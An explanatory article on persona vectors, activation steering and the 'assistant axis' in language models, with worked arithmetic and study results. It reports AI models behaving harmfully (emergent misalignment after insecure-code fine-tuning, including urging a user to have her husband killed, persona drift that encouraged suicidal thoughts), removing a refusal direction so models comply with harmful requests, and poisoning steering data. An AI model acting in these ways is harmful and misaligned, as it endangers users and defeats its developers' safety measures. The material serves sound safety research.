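# Persona vectors and activation capping: keeping a language model's assistant character stable

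## Background: activations, directions and shifts of character

Persona vectors and activation capping are techniques for controlling a large language model's character. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that corresponds to one character trait, such as flattery or malice. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Activation capping uses the direction that separates a chat model's default assistant from the other characters it can play, and keeps the model from moving too far from the assistant. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced capping. Both techniques respond to evidence that the helpful assistant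 character companies train into their models can change.

### From text to activations

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how a model processes a token. The model first converts the token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which carries general information about the word regardless of context, and adds information about the token's position. The list then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts: an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes the token's own numbers further. Each part reads the list and adds its result to it. This running list is called the token's residual stream. When "bank" appears near "water", "mud" and "fish", attention layers add that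 context to the residual stream of "bank", which then carries the sense of a riverbank. After the last block, the model uses the list to score every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. The length of this list is fixed for each model, and in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, it is 1,600. Activations change with the text the model is given, while the weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, whereas steering changes the activations without changing the weights.

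### Concepts as directions

A list of 1,600 numbers defines an arrow in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Much of the research on the insides of models assumes that certain directions in this space correspond to concepts, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Early support came from word2vec, a system that gave each word a vector. Lambert notes that taking "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands close to "queen". Experiments that change a model's activations give stronger support. Beckmann and Queloz describe a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers forced the activation along this direction to ten times its normal maximum, the model, asked about its physical form, claimed to be the bridge. The direction therefore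 influenced the model's output, as well as being active when the bridge came up.

To measure how strongly an activation expresses a concept, researchers take its projection: how far it extends along the concept's direction. Suppose a layer had only three numbers per token, and the direction (1, 2, 2) went with flattery. That direction has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector v = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). For a token with activation h = (5, −1, 0), the projection is the dot product

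h · v = 5 × 1/3 + (−1) × 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 1.

A second token with activation (4, 1, 3) has projection 4/3 + 2/3 + 6/3 = 4, so by this measure it is much more flattering than the first.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, h′ = h + αv, where α is the steering coefficient. With α = 3, the first token's activation moves from (5, −1, 0) to (6, 1, 2), and its projection rises from 1 to 4. It now has the same projection as the second token's activation but is still a different activation, because a projection measures only the component along v.

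Real models seem to represent far more concepts than a layer has numbers, which they can do only by letting directions overlap. This is called superposition. It causes what Beckmann and Queloz call interference, where activating one direction partly activates any other that is not at right angles to it. If the third number in the example went with politeness, the step that added 3 units of flattery would also have added 2 of politeness. We should therefore expect steering to have some side effects even when the direction is right. Beckmann and Queloz also warn against reading every projection as an amount. For a property that comes in degrees, the projection may track the degree, but for others it is closer to the strength of the evidence that the concept is relevant. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ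 over when two representations count as the same.

### The assistant as a character

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model does not consistently write as any one speaker. Lambert compares how two models continue the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives his name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Post-training, which produces this difference, usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can verify.

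Lu and colleagues describe the change in terms of character. To predict text well, a base model has to predict what a given person in the text would say next, so it can play many people. Post-training then teaches it to play one of them, the AI Assistant, who is helpful, honest and harmless. On this account, a chat model's good conduct comes from the role and lasts as long as the model stays in it.

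Experiments on what the assistant picks up from fiction fit this account. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on stories with helpful and dismissive characters. When told not to do something, one type of character mentioned bees and the other mentioned crows. The helpful characters' habit influenced the assistant more. When a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, made the assistant sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more. A base model prompted to act like an assistant was also influenced more by characters resembling its role. Mentioning bees is harmless, which makes it a clean way to measure this influence, but the result suggests that the assistant could pick up less harmless traits in the same way.

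Developers also shape the character on purpose. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) define character training as shaping the assistant persona, which influences a model's apparent values and beliefs as well as its manner. They also released the first open implementation. Lambert reproduces some of the results, including an example in which versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained to be sarcastic, caring or poetic were asked where to buy steroids. All of them declined, each in the style it was trained to use. Character training stores the character in the model's weights, and further training can overwrite it.

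### Two ways to lose the character

The best-known case of overwriting is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow flawed data produces broad harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They trained models to answer ordinary coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws, according to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026). When they then asked the models questions unrelated to code, the models suggested self-harm and voiced racist and sexist views. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a Spanish-language news report on the study's publication in *Nature*, states that about 6,000 training examples raised the rate of harmful answers on the tests from zero to 20 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that the rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was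 50 per cent. In an example from Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), a model told a user who had had enough of their husband that having him killed "could be a fresh start".

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misalignment did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. The second control makes it hard to blame the flawed code alone. A plausible reading is that the examples carry information about what sort of speaker would write them, and someone who slips vulnerabilities to an unsuspecting user is a different character from a teacher demonstrating them. Kaczér and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues did find some misalignment after fine-tuning on benign data, though far less, so the effect in the controls is better described as much weaker,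 not absent.

Betley and colleagues saw the effect most robustly in large models, and press coverage repeated that small ones barely change. But Kaczér and colleagues cite later work that induced it consistently in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and other work that found it in reasoning models. The known triggers now also include number sequences with sinister associations and unpopular aesthetic preferences.

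Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Fine-tuning may simply erode what the model learned in post-training. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues argue that learning to behave badly in general takes a smaller change to the weights than learning to behave badly in one area only, and that the result is more stable. Chen and colleagues argue that the training data activate a persona vector, a direction such as "evil". These explanations can all be partly true. The last has the most practical promise, because researchers can measure a shift along a known direction and push against it.

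A model's character can also shift during a conversation, without any training. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, in which the model's activations and behaviour move away from the default assistant. In their simulated conversations, coding and writing help kept the models close to the assistant, while therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI moved them away from it. In one conversation, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress, although the user had not tried to trick it. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona. Drift doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation starts from the default assistant again, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its altered character in every conversation. Some remedies are therefore applied during training and others while the model generates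 text.

### Steering before persona vectors

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) proposed activation addition, which needs only two prompts. For example, they ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted the second from the first, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model continued a new text. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with "you are so beautiful". A vector for weddings made GPT-2 XL mention wedding-related words in over 90 per cent of its continuations, up from about 2 per cent. On OPT, another openly released model, the method lowered a measure of toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

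The difference in activations between two prompts reflects much that is specific to those prompts. To reduce this noise, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs of prompts in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended in the letter of the answer that showed a behaviour and the other in the letter of the opposite answer. They took the mean difference in activations at that letter and added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. Adding a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 7B made it praise a plan to eat only dessert, and subtracting the vector made it recommend a balanced diet. They had GPT-4 score such free-form answers from 1 to 10, an early use in steering research of what is now called an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's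 responses.

The method worked unevenly. In multiple-choice tests on the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector for corrigibility (acceptance of correction) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but adding the sycophancy vector lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers degraded the text. Panickssery and colleagues also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and reported no significant effect. But subtracting the hallucination vector, as an operator would want to do, lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.57. The researchers had cut each question to two options, so guessing scores 0.5, and the drop was nearly half of the unsteered model's margin over guessing.

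Steering strengths from different studies are hard to compare. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common size across behaviours, while Lu and colleagues set theirs relative to the average size of the residual stream, so a coefficient of 2 can mean different strengths in the two studies.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones (recounted in *Minionese*, 2026, a study of safety across languages). Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports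 distinct directions for different categories of refusal, although steering along them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The lesson for character traits is that a direction can control a trait well without being the only one that does, or a complete account of the trait.

Most of the safety tests used in later studies also measure refusal. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests used to measure the attack success rate, the share of requests a model complies with. StrongREJECT grades how specific and useful a harmful answer is, so a model that agrees but says nothing of substance scores low. XSTest measures needless refusal using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

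Applying these tools to character involves several tasks, each of which relies on the ones before. Researchers extract a direction for a trait or for the assistant itself, then measure how far a model has moved along it. They use that measurement to try to predict which training data will shift the model's character and to prevent the shift during fine-tuning. At run time, they cap activations to keep the assistant's character stable. They also check these interventions for side effects and lost capability.

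## Extracting a direction for a trait and testing it

Chen and colleagues' pipeline turns a short description of a trait into a persona vector. Earlier contrastive methods needed a set of paired questions for each behaviour, but in this pipeline a language model writes all the material. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reused the pipeline for ten personality traits, two opposite ones for each dimension of the Big Five model in psychology, and described each step.

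### From a description to a set of answers

A large language model generates five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric from the description of the trait. In each pair, one prompt encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The researchers use half of the questions to extract the direction and keep the other half for testing. For the trait "consistent", meaning a preference for routine and tradition, one prompt told the model to favour established methods and avoid experimental ideas, and its partner told it to do the opposite. One question asked how a company should approach updating its business strategy.

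The discouraging prompt partly determines what the vector measures. In this example it is an instruction to be inventive, so the vector runs from inventive to traditional rather than from ordinary to traditional. Feng and colleagues found that the vectors for opposite traits point in nearly opposite directions, but writing the prompts this way would by itself produce some of that opposition.

The target model, whose character the researchers want to control, then answers the extraction questions under every prompt. Five prompt pairs and twenty questions give 200 answers, 100 for each side of the pairs, according to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026).

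Prompts written by a weaker model can still produce an effective vector. Feng and colleagues had four models write the prompts, then steered Llama 3 8B with the resulting vectors. They scored the steered model on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five dimension. A judge rates each of two opposite traits from 1 to 5, and the ratings add up to a maximum of 10. Vectors from prompts by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 9.60, those from the open 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 9.28, and those from a Qwen2.5 model of about one billion parameters 8.93. All three averages were higher than the 8.39 that the researchers got by putting a single adjective in the prompt.

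The form of the prompts has a larger effect on the direction itself. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) studies base models, which haven't been trained to follow system prompts. Its prompts describe a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, and the model continues a sentence about what Alex would do in some situation, such as finding a neighbour's wallet. For the trait "evil", the paper also tests dialogues and short stories. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It was below 0.5 for the vectors from every pair of formats.

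All three vectors still raised the evil score of the model's text, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. From an unsteered average of 1.6, the score rose by an average of 12.8 points with the description vector, 9.9 with the dialogue vector and 12.2 with the story vector. The kind of evil differed. The description vector produced more characters who lashed out when challenged, while the dialogue vector produced more who justified harm on moral grounds and rarely produced sadism. As with refusal, several directions can control what people call one trait.

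A model told to show a trait such as malice may refuse or produce nonsense, so a judge model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept only answers that scored above 50 on both. Of the pairs made with descriptions, 72 per cent passed this filter, compared with 28 per cent for stories and 14 per cent for dialogues. Replacing the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed the vectors little. For each of four traits, the new vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one.

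### Averaging, subtracting and choosing a layer

Researchers record the residual stream at each layer while the target model writes its answers. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then average over all the answers on each side. The persona vector at that layer is

v = m⁺ − m⁻,

where m⁺ is the mean for answers that show the trait and m⁻ the mean for answers that lack it. Because the averaging happens in two stages, a long answer counts no more than a short one.

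Here is the calculation with invented numbers, for a layer that has only three numbers per token. Suppose the judge kept two flattering answers and two frank ones. The first flattering answer has two tokens, with activations (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), which average to (3, 2, 2). The second flattering answer averages (5, 0, 4). The frank answers average (2, 0, 1) and (4, −2, 1). Then

m⁺ = (4, 1, 3), m⁻ = (3, −1, 1), v = (1, 2, 2).

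This is the flattery direction from the earlier example, with length 3. Suppose the target model once ignored the flattery prompt and gave a frank answer whose activations averaged (1, −2, 0). If the judge did not filter out that answer, m⁺ would become (3, 0, 2) and v would become (0, 1, 1). The new vector is less than half as long as the original and points about 19 degrees away from it, so filtering matters when the sample is small.

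Researchers also have to decide which tokens to average. Turner and colleagues took activations from short prompts, and Panickssery and colleagues took them from a single answer letter. A trait such as flattery appears over a whole answer, and Izawa and colleagues regard the difference in means as well suited to such attributes, though their case rests more on this fit than on measurement. Feng and colleagues tested the pipeline with different layers and prompt-writing models, but always averaged over response tokens. Researchers use the same average over answers a model gives while playing a character to get the role vectors used to find the assistant's direction.

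Feng and colleagues tested how the choice of layer affects steering in Qwen2.5 7B. They steered at five layers, always with a coefficient of 1, and had a judge score how strongly the answers showed each trait. Averaged over the ten traits, the score rose from 50.5 at layer 5 to 71.4 at layer 20, then fell to 56.7 at layer 25. For carelessness, it jumped from 15.6 at layer 15 to 84.4 at layer 20, then dropped to 17.5 at layer 25. The exact layer matters less than these figures suggest, since steering towards "outgoing" gave scores between 80.1 and 85.0 at every layer from 18 to 22. A coefficient of 1 adds the whole raw vector, and vectors from different layers may have different lengths, so some of the gap between layers could come from the length of the vector added.

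Izawa and colleagues compared the persona vectors of successive layers and found that the direction changed sharply at layer 20 in Qwen2.5 7B and at layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, then stayed constant through the final layer. Chen and colleagues had recommended layer 20 for most traits in the Qwen model and layer 16 in the Llama model, which are at or just after the layer where the direction settles. Izawa and colleagues report that this earlier search covered only every fourth layer.

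### Testing a direction by steering

Subtracting two means always produces a vector, even if that vector controls nothing. Doubts about whether such vectors work date from 2024. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Oozeer, Namjoo and colleagues, 2026) cites Braun and colleagues for the mixed reliability of steering vectors, and Tan and colleagues for the finding that success depends more on the quality and generality of the extraction data than on the model. Studies since 2024 have tested vectors trait by trait, and the results differ a great deal between traits.

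The basic test is to steer with the vector at several strengths and score the answers to the held-back questions. The table shows the scores Feng and colleagues obtained from Qwen2.5 7B for five of their ten traits.

| Trait | Coefficient −1 | 0 (unsteered) | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
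| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The scores for inventiveness and nervousness rise with each increase in steering strength. Carelessness rises too, but mostly between strengths 0 and 1, so an operator would need finer steps there. The model is already so dependable that steering can only make it less dependable.

Feng and colleagues think self-interest scored low because safety training resists the trait. But the vector may have been poor from the start, since the two means would hardly differ in the relevant respect if the model rarely behaved selfishly under the extraction prompts. The resistance is also not general, because Llama 3 8B scored 4.75 out of 5 on PersonalityBench when the researchers steered it towards the same end of the scale, which they call "antagonistic" in that test.

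On PersonalityBench, steering averaged 9.60, fine-tuning 9.61, and a prompt containing a model-written description of the trait 9.43. Feng and colleagues treat the fine-tuning score as the upper limit. A good prompt therefore gives a model a personality almost as well as steering does. Researchers can also use a vector to measure a model's activations along it, and can apply it during training.

A vector can score highly on a trait while ruining the text, so testers score coherence as well. Izawa and colleagues did this for six characters, including an evil, a humorous and a helpless one. Pushing a model towards an extreme character made coherence collapse sooner and more steeply than pushing it away from one. Scores on MMLU, a common multiple-choice benchmark, changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for every character except the hallucinating one, even at strengths where the text had already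 become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell only modestly at such strengths. MMLU may reveal little about the quality of a paragraph because its answers are very short.

A strong enough push in any direction will change a model's output, so a test needs a control. Moskvoretskii and colleagues first made the size of the push explicit by steering with h′ = h + cμu, where u is the persona vector scaled to length 1, μ is the average length of the activations at that layer and c is the coefficient. If μ were 12 (another invented number), c = 0.5 would add 6 units of the flattery direction, or (2, 4, 4). Feng and colleagues' formula with a coefficient of 1 would add only (1, 2, 2).

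They then compared each real vector with two controls of the same size at the same layer. One control was a random direction. For the other, they took the answers used to compute the real vector, flipped each answer's label with probability one half, and recomputed the difference in means. In the invented example, swapping the labels of the flattering answer (5, 0, 4) and the frank answer (2, 0, 1) gives (−2, 2, −1). This vector also has length 3, but it is at right angles to the flattery vector, so adding it would leave the projection on flattery unchanged. The shuffled control is stricter than the random one because it comes from the same text, so the comparison would reveal whether any split of the answers produced the effect.

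Across four traits and five stages of a model's training, the real vectors shifted the trait score three to ten times as far as the controls did, so a general disturbance to the model is unlikely to explain the shifts. With the description vector and its matching test questions, the evil score rose by an average of 11.2 points with a standard deviation of 26.5, so steering probably made some answers very malicious and had little effect on many others.

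All these results depend on LLM judges, and both groups compared their judges with people. Three human experts rated 200 of Feng and colleagues' steered answers from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 3.29 and the judge's was 3.28, with a correlation of 0.91. But the answers for each trait spanned four steering strengths, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to reach. People agreed with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' judge on 91 per cent of pairs, all of which contained one answer that the judge had scored below 20 and one above 70. The judges can therefore tell strong expressions of a trait from weak ones, but neither check gives much evidence about differences of a few points.

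### The attention heads behind the traits

Steering usually takes place in the residual stream, which carries facts, grammar and context as well as character. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering there reduces coherence because a vector extracted from the stream may include some of that unrelated material. They therefore looked for the parts of the model that write the character into the stream.

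An attention layer has many heads, each of which adds its own output. The researchers computed a persona vector for each head and took its dot product with the persona vector of the whole attention layer to measure how much each head contributes. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B scored highest for all six characters, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers set the outputs of the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 of the Qwen model to zero while a system prompt asked for the trait. Trait scores fell sharply, but coherence and MMLU scores remained stable. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect on the trait.

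Steering only these heads also did less damage to the text. While keeping coherence at 80 or above, the researchers could reach an average trait score of 60.7 for the humorous character in the Qwen model by steering the three heads, compared with 17.8 by steering the residual stream after the layer. The heads were the best of five places to steer in 11 of 12 comparisons on the Qwen model and 9 of 12 on the Llama model. The three exceptions on the Llama model were the attempts to make it more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, so harmful traits may depend on more of the network than traits of manner do. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, the researchers found such heads spread over several layers, so three heads are unlikely to be enough in every model.

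### When the directions appear

If a chat model's character is one of many that the model learned to play in pretraining, directions for traits should exist before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish copies of the model saved during pretraining. They extracted vectors from 17 of these checkpoints, the earliest saved after 4.2 billion tokens of training text and the latest after 6.1 trillion.

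After 4.2 billion tokens of pretraining, the model could not write coherent answers. By 12.6 billion, which the researchers put within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, they could extract working vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness. Steering that checkpoint with its own evil vector raised its evil score by 9.7 points. The vectors may have formed earlier, because the method only works once a model can write well enough to act out the trait. A working humour vector appeared later and was still weak at the end of pretraining, when steering with it raised the humour score by only 5.3 points. Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, already had working vectors for evil and impoliteness at its earliest published checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining.

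Moskvoretskii and colleagues also claim that vectors from very early checkpoints still steer the finished chat model, but their results support this better for some traits than others. The earliest evil vector raised the finished model's evil score by 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 11.30 for the vector from the last base checkpoint. The 0.09-point increase was statistically significant but too small for a reader to notice in the answers. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect on the finished model when they came from checkpoints before about 3 trillion tokens, roughly half of pretraining. The evidence is stronger for sycophancy, where the earliest vector raised the score by 4.7 points and the last by 7.1. The vectors also changed direction considerably during pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones.

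The evidence is stronger for vectors from late in pretraining, which carry over to the finished model. This supports the view that post-training draws out a character the model already has, which researchers at Anthropic call the persona selection model. Post-training still changes how easily a trait comes out. Steering with vectors extracted at each stage raised impoliteness by 38.1 points at the end of pretraining, 2.5 after fine-tuning on example conversations, and 17.8 after training on preferences between answers. The effect on evil rose from 16.5 to 32.3 points and then fell to 17.2. An auditor can therefore use a base model to find which directions exist, but still has to test the finished model.

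### Adding and subtracting vectors

If traits correspond to directions, adding two trait vectors should combine their effects. Feng and colleagues tested this by steering a Qwen model with the sum of its inventive and nervous vectors. The model scored 87.9 for inventiveness and 44.8 for nervousness, close to the 88.4 and 45.6 it scored when steered with the respective vector alone. Steering with the outgoing vector minus the compassionate vector kept the model sociable but made it less agreeable.

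Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal (nearly at right angles), so that changing one trait should leave the others alone. But the cosines they report are too high to fit that description. The cosine is 0.75 between calm and dependable, an angle of about 41 degrees, and 0.64 between outgoing and careless. They suggest that the overlaps reflect stereotypes in the training text, where calm people are reliable and sociable people are careless.

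The overlaps cause spillover, although it was moderate in the cases tested. The nervous and careless vectors have a cosine of 0.60. At a coefficient of 2, the nervous vector raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. Spillover also added up predictably when vectors were combined. On its own, the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Added to the unsteered score of 2.8, these make 11.2, the same score that the combined vector gave. In another test, varying compassion while holding the outgoing vector fixed moved the extraversion score by at most 1.2 points. But the compassion score was already around 90, so that vector had little room to have an effect. A harder test would be whether the outgoing vector makes the model careless, because the outgoing and careless vectors overlap strongly and carelessness is easy to induce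 in this model.

Feng and colleagues also combined vectors automatically. Before each reply, the model reads the conversation and predicts a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each Big Five dimension. The system drops coefficients close to zero and steers with the weighted sum of the remaining vectors. In one scenario, a food-truck owner with a long queue is invited to join a trade association. The unsteered model welcomed the offer and suggested putting it off, in calm, orderly prose. The steered model sounded harried. Over 800 such scenarios, the judge preferred the steered replies 73 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The method added about 0.6 seconds per reply. When comparing the depth and relevance of the information, the judge preferred the steered replies less than half the time for two of the six models.

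### When the extraction data are wrong

Models generate much of the data used to extract steering vectors, so errors can enter unnoticed, and an attacker could add them on purpose. Oozeer and colleagues corrupted the data to see how much corruption a vector can withstand. They tested three open chat models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on six behaviours, including power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, using 800 contrastive pairs per behaviour for extraction. They measured success by how strongly the steered model favoured the answer matching the behaviour in multiple-choice questions, rather than by the trait scores above.

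Oozeer and colleagues found that replacing up to 40 per cent of the data with strings of random characters had little effect on steering. Swapping the labels did more harm, and for most behaviours steering deteriorated clearly once more than 20 per cent of the pairs were the wrong way round. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. If a fraction p of typical pairs have swapped labels, the expected vector is

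(1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v.

Swapping examples between the two sets should shorten the trait vector without changing its direction. With 20 per cent of each set swapped, the vector should keep 60 per cent of its length, and with 40 per cent swapped, only 20 per cent. The measurements matched this pattern, with a small change in direction and a large loss of length. Replacing examples with random strings shrinks the vector much less, because it pulls both sets' means towards the same point. The length can be set separately to correct for the shrinkage, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues' formula does by scaling each vector to length 1.

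Examples of a different behaviour are more dangerous because they change the vector's direction. If they replace a fraction p of the data, the expected vector is (1 − p)v + pw, where v is the vector for the intended behaviour and w is the vector for the other one. If w were as long as v and at right angles to it, replacing 30 per cent of the data would turn the vector by about 23 degrees. When the two behaviours' vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, the corrupted vector steered less well towards the intended behaviour and began to induce the injected one, though in a few cases the larger models did not pick up the injected behaviour. When the behaviours were closely related, steering towards the intended behaviour sometimes improved, but the model also picked up the injected behaviour, which an operator who checked only the intended one could miss.

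Oozeer and colleagues tried replacing the ordinary mean with a robust mean designed by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to points far from the centre of the data. It undid most of the damage from random strings, swapped labels and opposed behaviours, while the other robust methods they tried helped much less. It could make the vector worse when the behaviours were closely related. When they mixed power-seeking examples into the data for wealth-seeking, the method treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers and moved the vector closer to power-seeking. Using about ten times as much data reduced the variation between runs but did not remove the effects.

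The judge in the persona pipeline should discard gibberish and answers that lack the requested trait, but its criteria don't exclude answers that also show another trait. To detect this, testers would have to score the steered model on other traits as well as the requested one.

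## Finding the direction that marks the assistant identity

A persona vector measures one trait, but the assistant character has many, and nobody has a complete list of them. Lu and colleagues therefore had models play hundreds of other characters, recorded the activations, and looked at where the activations from each model's ordinary behaviour fell among those of the characters. They used Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three have public weights, which give access to the activations the method requires.

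### Recording the characters

Lu and colleagues worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up a list of 275 roles, including ordinary jobs such as editor, lawyer and debugger, as well as a jester, a hermit, a ghost and a hive. Claude wrote five system prompts for each role and one list of 240 questions for all of them. The questions don't mention the roles, but they invite answers that vary with character. For example, a diplomatic character and an acerbic one would give different answers when asked how they view people who take credit for others' work. Five prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role, or 330,000 for each model.

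To record the default assistant, the researchers asked the same questions without a system prompt and with four neutral system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself". This also gave 1,200 answers.

A model told to be a ghost may answer as a ghost, answer as an AI with a ghostly manner, or decline the role. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the answers into these groups. Lu and colleagues threw out the answers in which the model didn't take on the role and averaged the other two groups separately, so one role could have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They kept a role if at least one group had ten or more answers. This left 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

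*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), which follows the same method, writes out the calculation. At a given layer, the role vector is

r = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n,

where aᵢ is the mean activation over the tokens of the i-th answer and n is the number of answers. A persona vector is the difference between two such means, whereas a role vector is a single mean. It therefore contains whatever all the answers have in common, such as being replies to questions. Subtracting the mean of all the role vectors from each one removes this common part and leaves what distinguishes one character from another.

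### Mapping the characters

Lu and colleagues then had several hundred vectors, each with thousands of numbers. They summarised them with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors are most spread out, the second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If a few components account for most of the spread, a role's projections onto them describe it nearly as well as the full vector does.

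In an invented example with two numbers per token, four roles have the values consultant (8, 5), reviewer (6, 7), ghost (2, 3) and bard (4, 1). Their mean is (5, 4), and subtracting it gives (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). These points are most spread out along the diagonal (1, 1), or about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1, so this direction is the first component. The consultant and the reviewer have projections of 2.83 on it, and the ghost and the bard have −2.83. On the second component, (0.71, −0.71), the projections are 1.41 or −1.41. Variance is the average of the squared projections, which is 8 for the first component and 2 for the second, so the first explains 80 per cent of the variance.

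The table shows how many components Lu and colleagues needed to explain 70 per cent of the variance among the real role vectors, and which roles lay furthest towards each end of the first component.

| Model | Components for 70% of variance | Roles at one end | Roles at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, trickster, bard |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | bohemian, wanderer, trickster |
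| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | consultant, reviewer, evaluator | ghost, hermit, wraith |

Lu and colleagues describe this space of characters as fairly low-dimensional, a description that fits Gemma better than Llama. Across 18,777 assistant responses from a public collection of chats, its components explained only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations, depending on the model. The researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

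The first component is much the same in all three models. Each model has its own activation space, so directions from different models can't be compared directly. Lu and colleagues instead measured how closely each role vector aligned with the component in each model (the role's loading) and correlated these loadings between models. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. The second component was similar in Qwen and Llama, with a correlation of 0.89, and ran from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager. Gemma's second component ran from informal roles to systematic ones. The third components had even less in common.

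The choice of roles could have produced some of this agreement. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which its input vectors vary most, and a list that mixes analysts and reviewers with tricksters and wraiths is likely to yield a component that separates them. As a partial check, Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, using prompts that encouraged and discouraged each one. The first component again separated traits people expect of an assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, from traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. The correlation between models was above 0.81. But Lu and colleagues used the same model to draw up both lists, so a list from another source would be a stronger test.

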